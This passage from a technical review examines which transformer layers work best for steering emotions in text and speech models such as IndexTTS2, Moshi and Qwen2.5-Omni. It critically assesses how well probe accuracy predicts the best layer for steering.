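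The fear vector introduced a new plot before it broke the grammar. This evidence is anecdotal, from one prompt and one layer, and GPT-2 also invents plots without steering. The vector may also have captured danger or strangeness in general, since its source texts contrasted places such as a rooftop and a meadow.

### Early layers in speech models

The most direct evidence of damage from early injection comes from *CoCoEmo* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which steered two text-to-speech systems, IndexTTS2 and CosyVoice2. In each, a 24-layer transformer turns the text into a sequence of sound tokens, and a second network turns these into audio. The researchers built each emotion vector from recordings of the same speakers in emotional and neutral voices, saying the same words where possible. After adding a vector, they scaled the activation back to its original length.

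The first experiment steered one layer at a time and used a classifier to estimate the probability that the speech expressed the target emotion. In IndexTTS2, layers 6 and 8 worked best, at about a quarter to a third of the depth. In CosyVoice2, layers 17 and 14 worked best, at about 74% and 61% of the depth. Steering layer 0 of IndexTTS2 made the speech much harder to understand.

*CoCoEmo* argues that shallow layers are poor places to steer IndexTTS2 because the system also receives an explicit emotion setting as input. Later layers can still use that setting, so it dominates a vector added near the start. This could explain a weak effect at layer 0, but not unintelligible speech, which fits the first prediction better because a change at layer 0 affects everything the model computes about which sounds to produce. The strength of the added vector may also have contributed. The researchers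 multiplied every layer's vector by 3.5, and the layer 0 vector may have been longer than the others relative to its layer's activations.

In their next experiment, they steered several layers of IndexTTS2 together. For each combination of layers, they chose the highest strength that raised the word error rate by no more than half a percentage point from its normal 4.87%. This makes the comparison fairer, because every combination had roughly the same limit on damage.

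| Steered layers | Strength | Probability of target emotion | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.0 | 0.129 | 5.00% |
| 6 and 8 | 6.5 | 0.251 | 5.00% |
| 6, 8 and 1 | 6.0 | 0.483 | 5.12% |
| 6, 8, 1 and 7 | 4.5 | 0.510 | 5.28% |
| 6, 8, 1, 7 and 2 | 4.0 | 0.527 | 5.15% |

Adding layer 1 to the layers that receive the vector nearly doubled the probability of the target emotion and barely affected intelligibility. So early layers can be useful in this model, and neighbouring layers can respond very differently. Layer 1 may work well only when the vector is also added at later layers, which could strengthen the emotion again after the model has weakened it. In CosyVoice2, by contrast, adding a third, fourth or fifth layer to the best two did not improve results.

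Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, also reports that spreading the injection worked better in preliminary tests than concentrating it at specific layers, but gives no figures for the comparison. Kuli added emotion vectors for every frame of audio at layers 0, 8 and 24 of Moshi, a 32-layer model that can listen and speak at the same time.

The strength of the added vector decreased with depth, from 30% of the residual stream's typical length at layer 0 to about 22% at layer 8 and about 7% at layer 24. The strongest addition was therefore at layer 0, the layer that had caused serious problems in IndexTTS2.

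Steering did make Moshi's speech less intelligible. Kuli had the model read 720 emotionally neutral sentences, so that only the delivery could change. The word error rate was 24.3% without steering, 32.2% with the anger vector, 51.4% with sadness, 61.8% with happiness and 71.5% with surprise. With four random vectors of the same length, tested on 240 sentences each, it was only 21% to 29%.

So the size of the push alone cannot explain the damage. Measured by the Jacobian, later layers responded strongly to the emotion directions and hardly at all to the random ones. Some of the extra errors may also come from the speech recogniser, which can be less accurate on very emotional voices. Because Kuli always steered the three layers together in these tests, the results do not show how much of the damage came from layer 0.

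The vectors also did not always produce the right emotion. For speech generated with the anger vector, a classifier gave "happy" an average probability of 0.33 and "angry" 0.18. It gave "angry" 0.72 on real angry recordings. The surprise vector made the voice sound mostly happy. The vectors for anger, happiness and surprise point in similar directions, so the choice of layer is probably not the main problem.

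### From speech to text

Text and speech models both use a residual stream and attention, so the basic mechanism should be the same. In both, a vector added in an early layer passes through many later layers, and how those layers change it depends on its direction as well as its length.

The best layer numbers are less likely to transfer to text models. They already differ between the two text-to-speech systems, and most text models have no separate emotion setting that competes with the vector. In a speech model, the same layers also determine the sounds and their timing, so an injection can make a word unintelligible without affecting its meaning. Every token a text model writes is spelled correctly, so damage from an early-layer injection would show up as repetition, wrong grammar or a misread prompt.

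Text-to-speech results also can't show whether a vector changes the content, because the script fixes the words. Moshi can choose its own words, and Kuli tested this with spoken replies to emotional recordings. The anger vector reached 26% of the classifier's score for real angry speech, compared with 25% for fixed sentences. The happiness vector fell from 76% with fixed sentences to 52%, and the sadness vector fell from 145% to 70%. Letting the model choose its words did not make the emotion clearly stronger for any vector. But the classifier scores the voice, so it could have missed a sad message spoken in a flat voice, and nobody scored the content of the replies.

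The IndexTTS2 table compares layers at a similar loss of intelligibility, and the same method would work for text with few changes. Raters would also have to score tone and content separately. It would be useful to include both prompts like "How does he feel?" and prompts like "What just happened?", because only the first kind leaves the content open.

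## Why the best layer for reading emotion may not be the best for adding it

Training a probe takes much less work than steering a model at every layer and scoring the replies, so researchers often use a probe to choose the injection layer. Yong and colleagues put EmoVec at the final layer for this reason. Researchers who use this method infer that the model represents an emotion best at the layer where a probe detects it most accurately, so adding the emotion there should change the reply most.

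### Where the reasoning can fail

As earlier sections showed, accuracy usually levels off over many layers, so there is often no single best layer for reading. A probe can also rely on cues, such as sentence length, that the model may not use.

The reasoning also leaves out what later layers do to the added vector. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) write in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that a concept can be easy to read at a layer where the output responds erratically to small changes in the steering vector. They tested an early, a middle and a late layer in each of three models, and steering towards positive sentiment worked best at the middle-to-late layers.

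### Different directions at the same layer

Even within one layer, the best direction for reading can differ from the best direction for steering. In the toy model from the first section, neutral texts average (2, 1) and fearful texts average (5, 5), so the fear vector is (3, 4). Suppose that within each group, the first entry has a variance of 9 because it also depends on the text's subject, and the second has a variance of 1. The ideal linear probe here, the Fisher discriminant, puts little weight on the noisy first entry. It divides each entry of the fear vector by its variance, which gives (0.33, 4).

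The table compares the two directions, both at length 5. Separation is the distance between the group averages along a direction, divided by the standard deviation within a group.

| Direction | Separation | Where it moves the average neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Fear vector, (3, 4) | 2.5 | (5, 5) |
| Probe direction, (0.4, 5.0) | 4.1 | (2.4, 6.0) |

The probe direction separates the groups much better. But adding it hardly changes the first entry, so the result is not much like a typical fearful text.

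Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models with a family of directions between these extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the difference between the group averages, Σ is the covariance within the groups and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for variation within the groups, as a probe does. As λ grows, w approaches the plain difference of means.

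They tested two concepts, truthfulness and whether a review was positive or negative, at ten depths per model. They compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so that no direction could do better just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 cases, the best directions for steering were at least as close to the difference of means as the best directions for reading.

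A probe's weights may therefore steer badly at a layer where a difference of means would have worked. This could partly explain why steering a single layer failed in *Stories in Space* (2026). The paper chose layer 9 because its probes were close to their best there, but adding the probe weights at that layer did not change the model's behaviour. When it added the weights for happiness, probes detected the effect in only the next few layers. Steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output.

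*Stories in Space* attributes the fading to self-repair, in which later layers cancel the change. The vector might instead have stayed in the residual stream, in a direction that the later probes did not measure. Either way, a layer that was nearly the best for reading emotion was a poor place to add it with a single injection.

### A sweep of every layer

In September 2026, Wang, Dang and colleagues tested whether the best layers for reading emotion are also the best for adding it. They used three models that accept text, audio and images: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5. Their 375 samples covered anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness, with 25 samples per emotion in each format.

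At each layer, the researchers subtracted the average activation on neutral samples from the average on samples of one emotion. From this difference, they removed the two directions along which the whole dataset varied most, then scaled the remainder to length 1. They added the resulting vector, at a relative strength of 0.12, to the activations at the end of a neutral prompt and at every token of the reply.

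A separate emotion classifier estimated the probability that each reply expressed the target emotion. The steering effect is the increase in this probability over unsteered replies. As a control, the researchers added random vectors of the same length.

This design avoids several of the problems with layer comparisons discussed earlier.

For the main experiment, they steered Qwen2.5-Omni at one layer at a time, for all 28 layers. With three emotions, two strengths, 20 prompts and five random seeds, this produced 16,800 replies. Steering had almost no effect at layers 0 to 5 or 25 to 27. At the higher strength, the best layers were these:

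| Emotion | Best layer | Increase in the emotion's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 18 | 0.194 |
| Anger | 17 | 0.079 |
| Sadness | 20 | 0.040 |

Averaged over the emotions, the effect peaked at layer 20, or at layer 18 with the lower strength of 0.08. The probe was most accurate at layer 27, the last layer.

The evidence is good only for joy. Each value in the table is an average over 100 replies. If the scores for sadness vary about as much as those for joy did in a related test, the standard error is roughly 0.03 to 0.04. With 28 layers tested, chance alone could then easily produce an increase of 0.040 in at least one of them. Sadness also had a second peak at layer 5 with the weaker injection.

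### How large the gap is

The paper's headline figure is that steering in the middle-to-late layers is about 26 times as effective as steering at the best layer for reading. It comes from a smaller test of joy on 30 prompts:

| Layers steered | Increase in joy | 95% interval | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
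| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

The factor of 26 is 0.549 divided by 0.021, so it compares steering four layers with steering one. Comparing single layers gives 0.152 / 0.021, or about 7. The remaining factor of about 3.6 comes from steering four layers instead of one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the position of the layers matters more than their number, which holds for these ratios but not for the absolute increases. Moving one injection from layer 27 to layer 18 raised the probability of joy by 0.13, while injecting at three more layers raised it by another 0.40. To separate the effect of position from that of total strength, one could inject at layer 18 with four times the strength, or at four layers near the output.

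Even the sevenfold gap is very uncertain, because the effect at layer 27 is close to zero and this makes the ratio unstable. Subtracting the random-vector scores first would change the ratio from 7 to about 110. The difference of 0.13 is a more sensible measure. Its standard error is about 0.10 if we treat the two intervals as independent, so this test alone does not clearly separate the two layers.

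The sweep is better evidence because it used more replies and showed a clear rise and fall across neighbouring layers. It supports the conclusion that, at this strength, adding joy works better in the middle-to-late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni than at the end, though it doesn't support a precise ratio.

The researchers also steered 12 pairs of layers, and in 8 of them the effect on joy was larger than the sum of the effects of steering each layer alone. They take this as a sign of synergy between layers. But a classifier's probability often rises slowly at first and then steeply, so doubling the steering strength at a single layer might also more than double the effect.

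### What the reading peak measures

Wang and colleagues trained probes on audio or images, tested them on text and averaged the two accuracies. This average peaked at layer 27. It should be higher at layers where the model represents an angry voice and an angry sentence in similar ways, so a probe trained and tested only on text could do best at a different layer.

The best transfer accuracies were about 56% and 57%, compared with 20% for chance. With only 125 texts, the standard error is about 4 points. By layer 20, the probe had reached 95% of its peak accuracy, which is less than 3 points below the peak.

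Layer 20, the best layer for steering, was also nearly as good as any for reading. Above it, reading stays accurate but steering stops working. In this model, the main problem with a probe is that its accuracy doesn't show this decline in steering at later layers.

The correlations between the curves support the same conclusion. Before extending the test to the other two models, the researchers decided to call a result a dissociation if the correlation between reading accuracy and steering effect across layers was below 0.30, or if the two peaks were at least five layers apart.

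| Model | Layers | Best for reading | Best for steering | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 (depth 1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 9 | 0.36 |

All three models meet the criterion for the gap, but none meets the criterion for the correlation. Layers that are better for reading emotion tend to be somewhat better for adding it. A gap of five layers is also easy to reach when one curve has a long plateau.

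### Three models and one band of layers

The steering peaks lie between 0.48 and 0.74 of the model's depth, while the reading peaks range from 0.29 to 1.00. Wang and colleagues call the steering band an architectural invariant and generally recommend injecting at depths of about 0.5 to 0.75.

Three models are too few to show that the peaks generally fall within this band. The three peaks define the band, so they had to fall inside it. Three depths chosen at random would lie within a range that narrow about 17% of the time.

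The MiniCPM peak may not be real either. Steering four layers of each model towards joy raised the probability by 0.415 in Phi-4 (95% interval 0.289 to 0.536) but by only 0.022 in MiniCPM (−0.064 to 0.122), even though one of the four MiniCPM layers was layer 18, right next to the supposed best layer. A sweep always has a highest point, even if no layer has any effect. Without MiniCPM, only two models remain, and their peaks are a quarter of the depth apart.

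The recommended range fits some other evidence, such as the results from Claude and Llama 3.2 1B, where middle layers worked. It does not fit IndexTTS2, one of the speech systems in *CoCoEmo*, where earlier layers worked best.

### Fluency and content with four layers steered

Adding joy at four layers of Qwen2.5-Omni raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.62 to 8.39, an increase of 49%. Its fluency score from GPT-5.5, an independent judge, hardly changed (−0.03). The two results are compatible because a model that favours joyful wording will predict an encyclopedia less well, even if its own sentences are fluent.

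Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems went from 16% to 18%. This is weak evidence that reasoning was unimpaired, because accuracy was already too low to fall much.

GPT-5.5 also measured a smaller emotional effect than the classifier did. On 150 prompts, it measured an increase of 0.246 in joy, but only 0.023 in sadness and 0.024 in anger. The finding that adding emotion works best in the middle-to-late layers is therefore mostly about joy.

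The injection could also override the model's image or audio input. In one example, the model's description of an image labelled as angry became celebratory, and the classifier's probability of joy rose from 0.00 to 0.99. The researchers did not score the accuracy of such descriptions, so the change in tone may have come with false content.

These checks show that this four-layer injection left the text readable. They don't compare layers, so they don't show which layer adds the most joy for a given loss of fluency.

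### Before or after the emotion word appears

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to explain why late injection fails. In 90 runs of Qwen2.5-Omni, each conditioned on an emotion, they checked at which layer the word for that emotion entered the top 50 tokens. The word's typical rank was around 10,000 up to layer 22, then jumped to the top of the vocabulary at layer 23.

In their account, steering works best at layer 19, the probe nearly reaches its maximum at layer 20, and the emotion word appears at layer 23. They think injection works while the emotion is stable but the word is not yet fixed. At layer 27, the word is already fixed.

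Whether steering peaks before reading depends on which layer is used as the steering peak. In the sweep, steering peaked at layer 18 or layer 20, depending on the strength, and 19 is the midpoint. If layer 20 is used, steering and reading peak at the same layer. The researchers had also predicted that the steering peak would lie within four layers of the emotion word. Layer 19 just meets this condition, but layer 18 would not.

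Commitment also doesn't fully explain the result. As the earlier derivation showed, a vector added after the last layer still changes every logit, so the model's output can still be influenced at that point. At a relative strength of 0.12, the vector may have been too small to make joyful words likely after a neutral prompt, or it may have favoured unsuitable words. A stronger injection at layer 27 would help to decide which explanation is right.

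Late layers can be the best place to steer single-word answers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) studied prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The logit lens did not rank the right answer first at any layer up to 15, and began to do so between layers 18 and 24. Steering towards a chosen answer worked best at the layers where the lens did well, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 in five kinds of task. Steering at the middle layer usually did little or nothing.

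The two studies measured different outcomes. Billa tried to raise the probability of one specific next word, while the other study used replies of up to 80 tokens, which can be joyful without containing the word "joy".

### A formula for the best layer

Wang and colleagues also propose a formula in which steering requires both a readable emotion and enough remaining layers:

effect at layer L ∝ max(0, accuracy(L) − θ) × max(0, last layer − L − τ)

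The first factor is zero until the probe's accuracy exceeds a threshold θ. The second factor shrinks as the layers get closer to the output and reaches zero when τ layers remain. Each factor corresponds to a plausible reason for failure, but the researchers chose θ and τ separately for each model to match its steering peak. The next table applies the formula to one invented accuracy curve for a model whose last layer is 27.

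| Layer | Accuracy | θ = 0.54, τ = 0 | θ = 0.30, τ = 0 | θ = 0.30, τ = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.70 | **0.30** |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0 | **2.20** | 0 |
| 20 | 0.55 | **0.07** | 1.75 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 27 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula can put the best layer at 10, 16 or 20, depending on its two parameters, so matching a single peak is weak evidence for it.

The fitted values vary as widely as those in the table. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they were θ = 0.54 and τ = 0, which gave the correct layer, 20. For Phi-4, they were θ = 0.24 and τ = 14, which gave layer 16 instead of 15. With τ = 14, the formula gives zero effect from layer 17 upwards, so it could not have given a layer later than 16.

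In MiniCPM, the best fit still predicted a peak at layer 10, while the measured peak was at layer 19. Wang and colleagues suggest that a third, model-specific factor is missing. There may also have been no real peak to predict. A fair test would set θ and τ using some models and then predict the best layer in others.

### Other ways to choose a layer

Choi and Weber chose layers where probe accuracy rose most sharply, rather than where it was highest. For each of the 80 layers of LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, they took the accuracy of a probe that distinguishes joy from anger and subtracted the accuracy one layer below. They steered the three layers with the largest increases, reasoning that these layers had just received a lot of emotional information. Using three layers made the result less dependent on one lucky measurement.

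They asked the model to write one sentence while they added the probe direction for joy or anger at every token. Three people who did not know the condition rated the sentences from 1 to 10:

| Steered towards | Pleasantness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| Anger | 1.1 | 2.5 |

The tone changed dramatically, but the angry sentences were close to unintelligible, and about 40% of their recognisable words were swear words. Both conditions used the same layers and strength, so layers that work well for joy can work badly for anger, at least at that strength. Choi and Weber also warn that steering a large fraction of the layers always produced incoherent text. They did not compare their three layers with any other three, so the test shows that the chosen layers can work, but not that the rule finds better layers than another choice would.

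In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) chose layers by d′, the measure of separation from the toy example, computed along the steering vector. They tested five behaviours, including flattery and a preference for short-term rewards, in three models. A full search covered 22 layers and five strengths. On multiple-choice questions, the layer with the highest d′ typically gave 83% of the best possible improvement. Trying the top three layers gave 97%.

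In free text, how well d′ worked depended on which tokens were used to build the vector. When the vector was averaged over the whole reply, the top layer achieved 89% of the best improvement, but it achieved 33% when the vector came from the last token alone.

This is evidence for choosing layers by readability, and it does not necessarily contradict the results for Qwen2.5-Omni. The measure d′ uses the same direction for reading and steering, while Wang and colleagues used probes transferred from other formats. Hundia and colleagues also measured how much improvement was lost rather than how many layers separated the peaks. If many layers steer well, missing the best one by seven layers may reduce the improvement only slightly.

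However, separation did much worse in *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026), which compared several rules for choosing one, two or three layers on six personality tasks in five models. A rule based only on separation did worse than random choice in 10 of 15 comparisons. The results may disagree partly because *TOPOSTEER* used a fixed strength, while Hundia and colleagues tuned the strength at each layer.

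Their own rule scores each layer using the pairs of examples from which the vector is built. Each pair gives one difference between activations, which they treat as a point in space. The score is the total length of the shortest network connecting these points, so the rule favours layers where the differences are widely spread. They argue that this spread matters and that earlier rules did not account for it.

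The results don't clearly support this. The researchers compared the spread score with LayerNavigator, an existing rule that combines separation with the consistency of the differences. When they steered the layers together, the spread score did better in seven comparisons, worse in seven and tied in one. A version that uses only the directions of the differences, not their lengths, did better in ten and worse in four.

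Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, recommend almost the opposite, which is to use layers where the differences point in similar directions just before the reply begins. They tested 20 traits and styles, from apathy to cooking metaphors, in three models. Searching only the 15 best-aligned layers reduced the average number of trials needed to get close to the best result from 13.7 to 8.2, but noticeably hurt the outcome in 8 of 60 cases.

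They also found that the best layer varies considerably from concept to concept. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had found that the best layer within a model was remarkably consistent across many datasets. But it scored the letters of multiple-choice answers, and that shared format could favour the same layer whatever the subject, so the result may not apply to emotional replies.

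| Source | Layers it favours | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and Weber | Probe accuracy rises fastest | Joy and anger in text |
| Wang and colleagues | Depths of about 0.5 to 0.75 | Joy, anger and sadness in text replies |
| *CoCoEmo* | Steering is effective and speech stays intelligible | Emotional speech |
| Hundia and colleagues | Groups separate most along the vector | Five behaviours, none an emotion |
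| Nguyen and colleagues | Differences between pairs are most spread out | Six personality tasks |
| Robertson and colleagues | Differences point in similar directions | 20 traits and styles |
| Billa | The right word already ranks first | Single-word answers |

In *CoCoEmo*, the layers that were good for reading emotion were broadly the same as those that were good for steering it, but the researchers based their final choice on the steering results and the word error rate.

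For emotion in text, a small sweep is still the safest method. Ten evenly spaced layers, three strengths and 20 prompts require 600 replies per emotion, or at most 48,000 tokens if replies are as short as Qwen2.5-Omni's. Retesting the best few settings on new prompts removes most of the advantage a layer gets from luck. A probe can help rule out layers where the emotion is barely readable, but the sweep should include layers below the probe's peak and score fluency as well as tone.
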